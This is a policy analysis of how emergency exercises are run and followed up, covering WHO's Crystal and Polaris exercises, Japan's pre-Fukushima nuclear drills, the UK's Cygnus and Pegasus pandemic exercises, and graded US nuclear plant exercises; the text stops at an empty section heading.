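The WHO's office for the Western Pacific publishes how many contact points could be reached in its tests, a figure that is hard to find for the IAEA's contact tests. Under the Regulations, every country must have a national focal point that is available to the WHO at all times. The office has tested these focal points in an annual exercise called Crystal since 2008. It skipped 2009, when the focal points were already in constant contact with the WHO about the H1N1 pandemic, but held the exercise in 2020 despite COVID-19.

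On average, the office reached 99 per cent of the participating countries and areas by email but only 64 per cent by telephone. The telephone figure was 57 per cent in 2008, peaked at 87 per cent in 2017, and had fallen to 60 per cent by 2024. In 2016, when the scenario was an outbreak of a new coronavirus, the office reached only eight of 28 participants by telephone.

If anything, these figures overstate how easily focal points can be reached. They leave out countries that did not take part, and they count a focal point as reachable even if the office had to use a different number from the registered one. The participants had also agreed to join an exercise, so somebody was presumably watching the inbox. In a real emergency nobody may be, and the office would then need to reach the focal point by telephone.

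The exercise has been more useful in other respects. The share of participants who joined a conference call rose from 29 per cent in 2016 to 100 per cent in 2024. Formal notification of the simulated event rose from 28 per cent in 2011 to more than 90 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 57 per cent in 2024.

Changing the type of emergency revealed a weakness that had not shown up in familiar scenarios. In 2022 the exercise simulated a new strain of influenza, and every participant supplied information for the secure website that the WHO uses to alert governments. In 2023 the scenario was a radiological event, and only 42 per cent did so. Respiratory viruses had featured in 11 of the 16 exercises. A focal point that has repeatedly practised for influenza may know whom to call at the health ministry but not at the nuclear regulator.

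Crystal has not become a ritual, since participants can fail it and the office publishes how many do. The telephone results still fit the definition of decay, because the exercise has found the same fault for 16 years without leading to a lasting repair. A wrong number is about as easy to fix as any fault in an emergency system, so difficulty is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the European data system. A small island's health department may still find it hard to keep somebody on duty every night.

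Real requests give a rough check on whether good email results in exercises carry over to practice. The Regulations require countries to give at least an initial reply within 24 hours when the WHO asks them to verify reports of possible health threats. In 2025 the WHO sent 255 such requests, according to Ramakrishnan, and received an answer to 61 per cent of them in that time. The figures are global, and a government may hesitate over a real outbreak for political reasons absent from an exercise. Even so, about 100 requests went unanswered for more than a day, which suggests that a focal point that is easy to reach by email during an exercise can still be slow to answer a real request.

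### Exercise Polaris

Since 2025 the WHO has also run a global exercise, Polaris, in which many countries respond to the same fictional outbreak. It rehearses the Global Health Emergency Corps, an arrangement launched in 2023 to connect national emergency workforces and help countries send each other staff. WHO (2025) and the organisers' presentation (Global Health Emergency Corps, 2025) describe the first exercise, but give slightly different numbers of participating countries. *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* (WHO, 2026) describes the second.

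| | Polaris I | Polaris II |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3–4 April 2025 | 22–23 April 2026 |
| Participants | 17 countries, or "more than 15" | 26 countries and territories |
| Health emergency experts | More than 350 | About 600 |
| Partner organisations | More than 20 | More than 25 |
| Fictional cause | A virus | A bacterium |

Polaris is a functional exercise in the terms used for the other programmes. Each participating country activated its emergency coordination structure and worked through the spread of the disease, its own staff shortages and requests for outside help. WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) reports that Malaysia's team worked from its national crisis centre and that Brunei tested surveillance and rapid response linked to its airport. Partner organisations stated in a survey which staff they could offer, and the exercise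 used their answers to match them with the countries' requests. Countries did much more in Polaris than in the IAEA's 2013 exercise, where most only confirmed receipt of a message.

Participation is still low. The 26 countries and territories are equivalent to about 13 per cent of the parties to the Regulations, while the IAEA's 2025 exercise involved more than 75 states. If all 600 experts worked for national teams, the average team had 23 people, but some experts probably came from partner organisations, so the true average was probably lower. The countries and territories also volunteered, so their performance is a poor guide to how the other parties would cope.

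The scenario tested emergency workforces but apparently not governments' willingness to cooperate. By the time the fictional disease had spread through 27 countries, the WHO had declared an international emergency, and participants could focus on finding and sharing staff. The public accounts mention no government that conceals its first cases or refuses to release staff because it expects to need them at home. As with the IAEA's exercises, control staff could play an invented country that does both.

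#### The results so far

Officials' comments offer some clues about what Polaris II found. The fullest public account of them is *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026), from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Rosana Aguirre of Paraguay's health ministry said that the region needed earlier public warnings and common standards for surveillance in local communities, and that this would take political will and sustained resources. A Colombian official cited the need for information systems that can exchange data, which the Commission's exercises had also identified since 2005. Other comments mostly praised existing arrangements or the value of cooperation.

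These observations are useful, but none comes with a responsible office or a date. Those could appear in the after-action report that the WHO promised in April 2026, which PAHO said would contain specific recommendations for each country and region. More than seven months after the exercise, the WHO does not appear to have published it. Participating governments may have received a copy, and findings on 26 countries would take time to agree. Until the report is published, outsiders know which countries took part but not which ones struggled or with what.

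There is also little public detail about the previous round. The WHO says that Polaris II built on countries' recommendations from Polaris I, but it does not list them. The visible changes are in the exercise itself, which had more participants and involved newly formed regional networks. A smaller exercise in South-East Asia followed the same pattern. In July 2025, more than 190 experts spent four hours responding online to a simulated food safety emergency, in an exercise that the WHO says drew on the previous year's recommendations. Food safety was worth choosing because it was one of the least tested capacities between 2016 and 2019. But organisers can change a scenario without the ministry action that most repairs to a health system require.

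Polaris now belongs to a longer programme called HorizonX, which is supposed to progress from tabletop to functional and full-scale exercises. According to the WHO, the programme will use the "7-1-7" targets. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more day and complete its first response measures within another seven. The targets would give an exercise a clear standard that participants could fail, and the WHO could publish how many countries met it.

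Funding may determine whether the series lasts long enough to show improvement. The Gates Foundation and another philanthropic organisation support the work on the emergency corps. Ramakrishnan reports an oversight committee's finding that the WHO's emergency workforce has shrunk by 23 per cent. Polaris has run yearly so far, but two exercises are too few to show whether it can survive a change of donors or a real pandemic.

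### Who has to act on the results

In a manual updated in October 2023, the WHO instructs its country offices to follow up recommendations from national exercises and to inform the regional office regularly about corrective action. The regional offices must document results and check whether WHO offices and governments have implemented the recommendations. This improves on the Commission's reports because follow-up is now part of someone's job. However, a WHO official cannot order a health ministry to hire staff or replace a laboratory.

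Someone in the national government needs to be responsible for acting on exercise recommendations. Amendments to the Regulations that took effect in September 2025 require countries to designate a national authority to coordinate implementation. Eleven countries rejected the amendments, but governments elsewhere could make this authority responsible for a list of exercise recommendations, provided they also fund it. Copper and colleagues recommend putting the proposed changes into existing national health security plans and budgets. A recommendation in a budget has funding and usually a responsible department, which will eventually have to tell the finance ministry how it spent the money.

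There is little sign of a public record that would show whether any of this happens. The WHO has a platform for tracking the recommendations of the committee that oversees its emergency work, but it does not appear to publish anything similar for exercises. Even the number of exercises is uncertain. The 2023 manual reports that the WHO had supported 150 since 2016, while *Building resilient health systems through simulation exercises* (Mayigane, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of more than 331. Probably either the manual was out of date or the two figures count different things, since otherwise the WHO would have supported more exercises in about two years than in the previous seven.

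WHO staff have pointed out the weakness in follow-up for years. It was on record in July 2019, and that December the WHO met in Tunis to discuss how to monitor and report exercises and which of its offices should do what. In 2020 Copper and colleagues called implementation a persistent challenge and announced a "roadmap" for it. In 2026 Mayigane and colleagues still described exercises as often isolated or without adequate follow-up. The WHO did act in the meantime by giving its offices explicit duties, but it has not published any measure of whether those duties led governments to fix the problems that exercises revealed.

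The WHO now encourages countries to set up permanent national exercise programmes. Under guidance described in WHO (2026), these programmes should be based on a country's main risks and turn lessons into changes in policy and operations. The WHO gives Ukraine as its example. In August 2024, specialists there trained to design and run exercises, and a month later several agencies held a tabletop exercise on a radiological emergency at a nuclear power plant. They found bottlenecks in coordination and a need for more local drills. Ukraine has since held more exercises on similar emergencies, but the WHO does not say in its account whether these retested the problems found earlier.

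A journal published a paper on the tabletop's findings in December 2025, though Ukraine was at war and had reason to keep weaknesses in its nuclear emergency response secret. The WHO received no report on 61 of the exercises it supported between 2016 and 2019. Most of these 61 probably dealt with less sensitive subjects, so if Ukraine could allow publication, security alone is unlikely to explain the missing reports.

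## Two national programmes opened by public inquiries: Japan and the United Kingdom

Public accounts of international exercises rarely reveal what officials already knew about a fault, or why they did not fix it. A national inquiry can sometimes find out, because it can demand internal records and question the people who wrote them. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which was independent of both the government and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). According to its 2012 report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, the commission held more than 900 hours of interviews, made over 2,000 requests for material, and used a legal right to demand documents for 13 items.

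The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which began in 2022, has made similar records public. One is the Northern Ireland Department of Health's *Exercise Cygnus Lessons Learned Report* (2023), an internal review of a 2016 exercise. It lists the least successful aspects of the department's command centres. The IAEA and the WHO usually leave documents like this to the governments concerned.

Inquiries also tend to miss faults that somebody quietly fixed, as does the study of the European Commission's health exercises. In Japan there is a partial check on this, because four separate bodies investigated Fukushima and their sponsors distrusted one another. Points on which the two official inquiries agree are therefore more convincing than the findings of either one alone.

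### A declaration rehearsed and then delayed

Japan held a national nuclear drill every year. In the drill of 21 October 2010, the prime minister received a proposal for notifying the public, formally declared a nuclear emergency and practised a video conference. *FY2010 Nuclear Energy Disaster Prevention Drill* (2010), published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, includes photographs of these steps.

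Less than five months later, the same prime minister, Naoto Kan, had to declare a real emergency. The Diet commission found that his office failed to do so promptly when it mattered most. The rehearsal seems to have started from a finished proposal that needed only his approval. If so, it left out the harder task of reaching a decision from confused first reports.

Other arrangements broke down too. The prime minister's office was supposed to deal with TEPCO through a local headquarters near the plant, but it gave instructions directly to TEPCO's head office and the plant, which confused the chain of command. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the main regulator, was supposed to act as secretariat for the response, but had not prepared for anything larger than past accidents.

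The poor communication left many residents unaware of the accident for hours. Even in the towns that hosted the plant, only about 20 per cent of residents had heard of it when the government ordered people within three kilometres to leave at 21:23 on the first evening. Many people within ten kilometres first learned of it from the evacuation order at 05:44 the next morning, more than 12 hours after TEPCO formally reported an emergency.

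Accounts of the pre-2011 drills often describe them as scripted performances that avoided severe accidents and combinations of disasters, and that officials held mainly as a formality. The photographs fit this description but show only the prime minister's part, and other participants may have had harder work. The evidence is better on why the drills left out certain accidents, because the Diet commission traced how regulators came to treat those accidents as not worth preparing for.

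### The accidents that regulators had set aside

The Fukushima accident became uncontrollable because the earthquake and tsunami cut off almost all the electrical power needed to cool the reactors. In 1993 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, had decided that nobody needed to plan for a long loss of the alternating current that runs most of a plant's equipment. It considered such a loss improbable and the plants sufficiently resistant to it. The Diet commission found that the Nuclear Safety Commission had asked the power companies to write the reasons for this conclusion.

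Officials narrowed the range of accidents in other ways:

- Measures against severe accidents covered failures that began inside a plant, such as a broken pump, but not those that began with an earthquake or tsunami.
- The safety body knew that Japan provided only three of the five layers of protection that the IAEA recommended, and did nothing about it.
- By 2006, NISA and TEPCO both understood that a tsunami higher than the Fukushima site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO was putting off a response but gave it no clear instruction.
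- After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the American regulator required every nuclear plant to have equipment and training for a total loss of power. NISA learned of this requirement but did not pass it on to the Japanese companies. The commission thought that doing so might have prevented the accident.

Under these assumptions, drill planners had no official reason to combine an earthquake, a tsunami and a total loss of power. Even bold and diligent planners could have written drills that were too easy, because other officials had already removed the hardest accidents from the plans that the drills rehearsed.

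The commission also explained why the companies and regulators wanted to keep the range narrow. TEPCO feared that new rules on severe accidents would force it to shut down reactors and weaken its position in lawsuits, since it had always maintained that the plants were safe. It treated these as the main risks, rather than the harm an accident could do to people living nearby. The regulators had approved the same plants and faced the same lawsuits, and NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A public drill for a severe accident would have been awkward for all of them because it would have shown residents that the government considered such an accident possible.

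Better drills would probably not have saved the reactors. The commission concluded that the staff could do very little once the plant had lost all power without severe accident measures in place. But it also thought better knowledge, training and equipment checks might have made the response more effective. At reactor 1, for example, the operators had no manual for using an emergency cooling device in these conditions and too little training on it. Staff elsewhere had to work out how to release pressure from a reactor by reading poor diagrams by torchlight. A realistic drill could have exposed both problems beforehand. It could also have shown that evacuation orders reached residents slowly, a problem unrelated to the reactors' design.

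### An earthquake drill in Niigata

Niigata prefecture is home to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, which a strong earthquake damaged in 2007. As a well-known story about the drills is usually told, the prefecture planned a drill in 2010 that combined an earthquake with a nuclear accident. NISA advised against it because the combination would cause residents unnecessary anxiety and misunderstanding. The prefecture then combined the nuclear accident with heavy snow instead.

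Snow was a plausible hazard, because Niigata has severe winters and blocked roads would make an evacuation much harder. But snow complicates only the response, whereas an earthquake can also cause the accident and destroy the roads, telephone lines and emergency centres that the response depends on. Replacing the earthquake with snow therefore left the evacuation organisers with some difficulty but removed any suggestion that the plant itself was vulnerable.

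The reason attributed to NISA is hard to accept, since any nuclear drill might worry people who live near the plant. Niigata residents also already knew of this danger, because an earthquake had damaged their local plant only three years earlier. A better argument for caution is that a badly explained drill can mislead people about how likely an event is, but officials could have addressed that by explaining the drill properly.

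Both official inquiries support the claim that Japan had neglected to prepare for combined disasters, though exactly what NISA told Niigata prefecture is less certain. The Diet commission's conclusions do not mention Niigata, but they confirm that preparations for combined disasters were late and that successive regulators had been reluctant to improve emergency arrangements. The government's own inquiry reached a similar view. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Wrap-up and Recommendations* found flaws in the preparation for large combined disasters, and the committee's summary of its final report, *最終報告（概要）* (2012), lists the lack of a combined-disaster perspective among its main themes.

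### What Japan changed in its drills

The national drills now assume a nuclear accident together with a natural disaster, the combination that was missing before, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's account of the government's response to the Diet commission. In the national exercise of 8–10 November 2019, the Cabinet Office says, participants had to decide on evacuations as the situation developed, and field drills took place alongside. Plans for a combined disaster now require the government's natural disaster and nuclear headquarters to gather information and make decisions together.

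Residents also took part, and some left the prefecture as they would in a real evacuation. Organisers practised distributing iodine tablets and moving people who needed special help. Four months later the government issued a report on the findings. The Cabinet Office of Japan says the report drew on expert views and a questionnaire for the residents who had taken part. Residents can help evaluate an evacuation because they can report whether the instructions reached them and made sense.

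After the accident, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which also began to grade the companies. It used nine criteria to judge drills in the 2017 financial year that simulated a loss of reactor cooling, and gave the most weight to information sharing, one of the weaknesses of 2011. It disclosed each plant's results at a meeting in July 2018, as reported in The Japan Times' *Tepco gets low rating nuclear accident drills draws criticism* (2018). TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Niigata received the lowest rating, and one of the regulator's members called the company's poor result "unforgivable".

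These are substantial improvements on the old drills, because TEPCO could fail, somebody outside the company decided whether it had, and the public learned the result. The IAEA has not published comparable grades for its largest exercises since 2005, and the earlier grades came from the participants themselves. However, Japan's grades apply only to power companies, and the national government has no equivalent examiner. The Diet commission had wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor the regulators and require regular progress reports from the government, which would have come closer to filling that role.

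It is also unclear how hard the new scenarios are. A combined disaster can be mild, and planners could repeat the same earthquake until everyone knew what to do. Japan's exercises now include the kind of accident it suffered in 2011, but the commission's deeper criticism was that officials prepared only for what had already happened.

### Exercise Cygnus

British officials chose a much more severe scenario for their pandemic exercise, Exercise Cygnus, held from 18 to 20 October 2016. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published version of the exercise report, describes an influenza pandemic close to the government's worst case. Half the population could catch the disease, and 200,000 to 400,000 more people than usual could die. Players joined in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it.

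Cygnus was a functional exercise in which more than 950 people took part, working from their usual workplaces where possible. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services, councils and health bodies of an area. They had to arrange their own meetings, except for four sessions of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Ministers attended, and the health secretary chaired one session.

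Planning had begun in 2014 but stopped during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and restarted in December 2015. The planners gave participants time to study the scenario and train for it. They also ran a tabletop exercise called Cygnet in August 2016 to prepare the health bodies. Most of the eight local forums revised their plans beforehand, and six had exercised their plans since 2014. The participants were therefore probably better prepared than people in the rest of the country.

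Public Health England still concluded from the exercise that, although the system of command was sound, the country's plans and capacity were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It set out 22 lessons under four findings.

The first was that nobody had an overview of the response. The 2011 national strategy came with at least eight other documents, and some of the plans and organisations it referred to no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 influenza pandemic, many of whom were leaving. Others arrived with plans they had written only in the preceding months and never practised.

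The second concerned the law. Many legal duties would hinder the response to a severe pandemic, and departments needed to know in advance which ones Parliament might relax. During the exercise, officials listed what emergency legislation would have to contain.

The third was that decision-makers did not understand how the public would react. They discussed mass burials and how to decide which patients the health service would treat, but there was no evidence that they had considered how people would respond to hearing about either. Public Health England attributed this partly to the exercise itself, which had no live news coverage.

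Lastly, local hospitals, social care and services for handling the dead could not expand enough to meet demand. The health service planned to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could look after them. In one area, each council had its own plan for excess deaths, but there was no plan for the whole area.

Public Health England also noticed that the exercise's limited size had made its own performance look better than it was. Its emergency managers could attend every participating local forum's meetings, but in a real pandemic they would have had to cover many more forums at once. Organisers of any exercise that involves only some regions could check whether a person who helped one region would be needed in several others in a real emergency.

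### How the report came out

Public Health England's introduction to the report is dated 13 July 2017, nine months after the exercise. The government did not publish the report. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* says that it was "not originally intended for publication".

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | The exercise takes place |
| July 2017 | Date of the report, which stays private |
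| May 2020 | *The Guardian* obtains a leaked copy, which is published |
| October 2020 | The government publishes a redacted version |
| July 2023 | The UK Covid-19 Inquiry releases Northern Ireland's own review |

The report remained private for more than three and a half years after the exercise, until it was leaked, as reported in BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (2020). An official version, which the department redacted under freedom of information law, came out four years after the exercise. Both releases happened before the Covid-19 Inquiry existed. The inquiry later published internal papers and questioned officials about what they had done with the lessons.

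One explanation for the secrecy resembles the reason attributed to NISA in Japan. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic* quotes a former senior government source who said there had been reluctance to release the results because "frankly it would terrify people". This is one anonymous person's account, and the government has not given it as the official reason. Another, more ordinary explanation is that officials had never planned to publish the report, so keeping it private required no decision.

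Secrecy had practical drawbacks. Not all care home owners took part in the exercise, yet the health service's plans depended on them taking patients from hospitals. If they had known in 2017 that local responders doubted the plan, they could have asked for a better one or prepared for the extra patients. Publication might not have changed much, because many published reports are ignored, but it would have let the people most affected learn of those doubts.

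Some press coverage from before the leak also exaggerated the size of the exercise. According to the PoliticsHome article, more than 1,000 organisations took part, but the report records just over 950 people. The Cygnus scenario was influenza, and officials used at least some of the results, so it is also wrong to describe the exercise as a coronavirus warning that ministers ignored.

### How many lessons had officials acted on?

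In a statement of 20 October 2020, the government replied that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and had "acted on each". The statement is reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that copies parliamentary records. The government's main example was a draft law for an influenza pandemic, which officials had already prepared and could quickly adapt into the emergency legislation of March 2020. The example is a good one, because Cygnus had found a need for legislation, officials had drafted it, and the government used the draft within four years.

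However, "acted on" is a weak standard, because a department can act on a recommendation just by holding a meeting. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that eight of the 22 recommendations were still incomplete in Scotland when COVID-19 arrived, including testing whether protective masks fitted staff and expanding social care. If officials can document that the other 14 were completed, Scotland's closure rate was 64 per cent, even though the government in London could truthfully say it had acted on every recommendation.

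The Scottish figure should not be applied to the whole United Kingdom, because England, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services and each could have finished a different set of tasks. The two Scottish examples involve equipment and staff, which take more money and effort than drafting a document, so the rate of 64 per cent may overstate how well prepared Scotland was.

The wording of the lessons made it hard to tell when they were complete. The first lesson was that organisations should ensure that their training and exercises are "consistent with best practice", with no named organisation and no date. Public Health England suggested that the appropriate bodies review the lessons and decide whether further action was needed. The European Commission's exercise reports had the same defect, and their writers, like Public Health England, had no authority over the bodies they were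 advising.

#### The defence of planning for influenza

The government has pointed out that it designed Cygnus for influenza and not for other pandemics. Influenza was then at the top of the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, and it made sense to exercise for the most serious risk. Planners in 2016 could not have known that the next pandemic would be a coronavirus.

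This is a defence of the choice of disease, but not of the unfinished work. Shortages of social care, masks that do not fit and contradictory plans would cause trouble in a severe pandemic of almost any respiratory disease, so officials did not need to predict COVID-19 to address them.

The government also said in its statement that Cygnus was not designed to identify how to prevent widespread transmission. That is accurate, since the exercise began in week seven with the virus already everywhere, but it is also a reason for concern about the design. Reducing transmission was still relevant at that stage, when, according to Public Health England's report, officials should consider stronger public health measures to disrupt it. But although the scenario was severe, starting in week seven meant that ministers did not practise the first weeks of a pandemic, when they would face the most difficult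 decision, whether to try to stop it.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended

The last part of the chapter on past experience in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) has the title "A lack of action". Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, proposed rules that would make inaction easier to see. They appear in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*:

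- The United Kingdom should hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and publish the results.
- Within three months of an exercise, each of the four governments should set out its findings, lessons and recommendations.
- Within six months, each should produce an action plan with specific steps.
- All exercise reports, action plans and emergency plans should go into one online archive, open to everyone involved in emergency preparedness.

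If these rules had applied to Cygnus, the findings would have been due in January 2017 and the action plans in April, both before the date on Public Health England's report. The shared archive would also have helped with the contradictory and outdated plans that participants complained about. The archive is for people who work on emergencies, so the separate rule on publication is still needed for the public to see the results.

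The deadlines apply to documents, though, and a government could meet all of them without buying any masks. Someone would still have to check whether the steps in the action plan had been carried out. In its response to the inquiry, the UK government promised to monitor the implementation of its commitments.

### Exercise Pegasus

The next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, followed from one of the inquiry's recommendations. Organisers first held a tabletop exercise called Solaris and collected comments from 17 local resilience forums. *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ, reports that these included complaints about inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. Local responders in Cygnus had raised similar problems nine years earlier. The complaints are too general to prove that nobody had fixed anything in between, but the organisers had the chance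 to include these problems in the main exercise.

Pegasus started at the beginning of an outbreak, which corrected the most obvious omission in Cygnus. Its three main days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered in turn the emergence of a disease, its containment and the reduction of harm once it had spread. According to a government statement copied by Parallel Parliament (2025), the disease was caused by a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Choosing one gave players a disease other than influenza without simply repeating COVID-19.

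Pegasus was also much larger than Cygnus. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that each phase had involved 6,000 professionals, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. The organisers also ran 16 focus groups and four surveys with 2,000 members of the public, in response to another finding from Cygnus, that officials had made decisions without knowing how people would react. Focus group answers are an imperfect guide to how people will behave in a pandemic, when they may be frightened or short of money, but they are better than untested assumptions.

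One member of the Lords objected that a real pandemic is relentless, while Pegasus took place on separate days. The three weeks between one main day and the next gave players time to rest and read about what was coming. The minister agreed that realism was important, but said the exercise was partly meant to ensure that people and processes were in place and that people knew each other. That is a reasonable purpose for training, but as a test Pegasus could reveal little about exhaustion, which the IAEA's ConvEx-3 exercises have revealed by running through the night with several shifts.

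#### Promises and results by late 2026

Before the exercise began, the government committed to communicating the findings and promised a report "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Afterwards it went further and stated plainly that the findings would be published, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). For Cygnus, by contrast, officials had planned a private report from the start.

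| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use early findings in a new pandemic strategy | Done; the strategy replaces the one from 2011 |
| Hold a fourth phase, on recovery, in summer 2026 | No public account found |
| Publish a full report in winter 2026 | No report found, but the promised season has only begun |
| Hold one major national exercise a year and publish its findings | Pegasus held in 2025; no full findings yet |
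| Monitor the government's response to the inquiry | Public dashboard online |

The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gives winter 2026 as the date for the full report, so the government is not yet late by its own timetable. It is late by the inquiry's, under which the findings from the three main days would have been due at the end of January 2026 and the action plans at the end of April. Officials could reply that the exercise would not be over until the recovery phase. Even then, if that phase took place in the summer as planned, the findings would have been due by the end of November.

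This shows that when a reporting deadline starts at the end of an exercise, an organiser can postpone the report by adding another phase. Recovery is worth rehearsing, and there is no evidence that the government added it to delay the report, but the delay leaves local responders waiting more than a year for the full results of what they did in September 2025. A short report after each phase would avoid the problem. The government seems to have had enough material for one, since it used early findings in its strategy.

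The Cabinet Office's dashboard, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), tracks what the inquiry recommended. Its page went online in November 2025, and officials last updated it on 27 November 2026. Holding a national exercise can count as progress on the dashboard, but the faults found in that exercise would need a separate list. The UK Health Security Agency, which helped to deliver Pegasus, already keeps something closer to such a list. In a paper for its advisory board, UKHSA (2025) reported progress on the lessons it had identified in 2023 from real incidents and exercises, along with new ones from 2024. If the government did the same for all the bodies that took part in Pegasus, outsiders could calculate a closure rate.

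How much of the work lasts may depend on funding. Another member of the Lords told the minister that local forums understood their roles better after Pegasus but lacked the funds to keep the staff they had trained. The minister pointed to £460 million of long-term investment in health and a pilot scheme for local forums, and deferred any further funding questions until after a test of a new protocol in March.

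The House of Lords National Resilience Committee was less confident in British preparedness than the minister. Its report *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, describes current plans as "largely out of date" because they deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and not with several that happen together or cause one another. Japan's inquiries made much the same criticism of its nuclear planning in 2012. Pegasus simulated a single disease, but the committee wants regular stress tests across different sectors, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).

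## US nuclear plant exercises: outside graders and varied scenarios

American nuclear power plants hold a major emergency exercise every two years, and two federal agencies grade it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, grades the operator. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster relief, grades the nearby state and local governments, whose officials would have to evacuate people. This goes further than the system in Japan, where the new regulator grades only the power companies.

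Outside grading did not stop the exercises from becoming predictable. The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) describes how this happened and requires operators to vary their scenarios.

### How the grading works

During an exercise, plant staff respond to a simulated accident from the control room and the plant's emergency centres. State and county officials receive the staff's messages and decide whether residents should stay indoors or leave, although nobody evacuates. FEMA advises the NRC on whether the state and local plans are adequate and whether the governments could carry them out. The NRC considers this advice when it decides on a licence.

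FEMA's programme manual sorts the faults that its evaluators find into three grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Time for correction |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 finding | A failure serious enough to cast doubt on whether officials could protect the public | 120 days |
| Level 2 finding | A failure that would not by itself endanger public health | By the next two-yearly exercise |
| Plan issue | A fault in the written plan, not in what people did | Normally the next annual update of the plan |

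The NRC requires the operator to hold a formal critique after each exercise and correct the weaknesses it identifies. NRC inspectors watch the exercise, then check whether the operator identified the weaknesses they saw. An operator that admits a mistake is generally in less trouble than one that overlooks it. The WHO was worried about the incentive to hide faults, and this approach weakens it.

The NRC has also tracked the share of emergency declarations, notifications and recommendations for protective measures that each plant's staff made correctly and on time in drills, exercises and real events. A score below 90 per cent over two years brings closer inspection.

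If an exercise does not test the plan satisfactorily, the NRC can require another one. Under its licensing regulations, it can also find that preparedness around a plant no longer gives "reasonable assurance" that officials and the operator would protect the public. If the faults remain four months after that finding, the NRC must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take some other enforcement action. Shutdown is not automatic, because the operator can argue that the faults do not matter much at its plant or that temporary measures are enough.

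### How graded exercises became predictable

The NRC found the same four features in almost all scenarios for the exercises held every two years. The first column of the table below lists them, and the other two columns are interpretation, based on how a graded exercise works.

| Feature | Likely reason for it | What players could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot stop the accident before radioactive material escapes | State and county officials would otherwise have little to do | Repairs make no difference |
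| The release comes after the operator has declared a General Emergency, the highest of four classes | Officials have time to prepare | There will always be a warning |
| The release stops before the exercise ends | Everybody can finish on schedule | The emergency will be short |
| The emergency rises through the classes in order | Evaluators can grade each declaration | The next step is always one class up |

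The simulated accidents were also technically implausible. Their timing was improbable, and many relied on an intermittent failure of the containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material inside. The NRC considered such a failure unlikely.

Grading had helped cause the problem. Operators had been through many graded exercises and knew what the NRC and FEMA expected. They worked with state and local agencies to write scenarios that would demonstrate every important function "in a manner that facilitates evaluation". To judge whether a county can order an evacuation, an evaluator needs a scenario in which the accident calls for one, and a planner who wants a good grade has good reason to make that accident happen at a convenient time. The IAEA's 2005 exercise relied on an improbable accident for much the same reason.

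The NRC called the effect on players "preconditioning". An operator's staff might wait for a gradual escalation that never comes, or county officials might assume that a General Emergency always leads to a large release. The agency also used "negative training" for exercises that teach the wrong response. This may be worse than a drill that teaches nothing, since a conscientious player who attends every exercise will learn the false pattern best.

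These exercises were only partly rituals, because evaluators could still fail a county that warned residents too slowly, and FEMA set a date for fixing the problem. But the exercises could not show how people would perform in an accident that did not follow the usual pattern.

### What attack scenarios revealed

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC began to examine how plants would respond to "hostile action", meaning an attack that uses violent force to destroy equipment, take hostages or intimidate the operator. NRC staff watched many drills based on such attacks and several force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tests a plant's guards.

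The NRC noted in 2011 that operators and local responders had successfully demonstrated their emergency capabilities for many years. Its drills, inspections and reviews nevertheless found problems that the usual accident scenario had hidden:

- Emergency plans could assign local police to direct evacuation traffic while the same officers were needed to fight an armed attack.
- Some operators had given emergency tasks to security guards, who would probably be busy defending the plant.
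- Repair teams and engineers were supposed to gather in centres on the site, which they might be unable to enter during an attack.
- The normal instructions to assemble and be counted could put the people needed to save the reactor in danger.

The Department of Homeland Security reviewed preparations for an attack at every plant site and often found gaps in how local agencies had planned their resources. Some of these gaps could have been found without an exercise, by carefully comparing the written plans. Still, they had gone unnoticed despite a long record of good grades, much as a weakness in the WHO's Crystal exercise had gone unnoticed when the scenarios involved familiar influenza.

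### The 2011 rule

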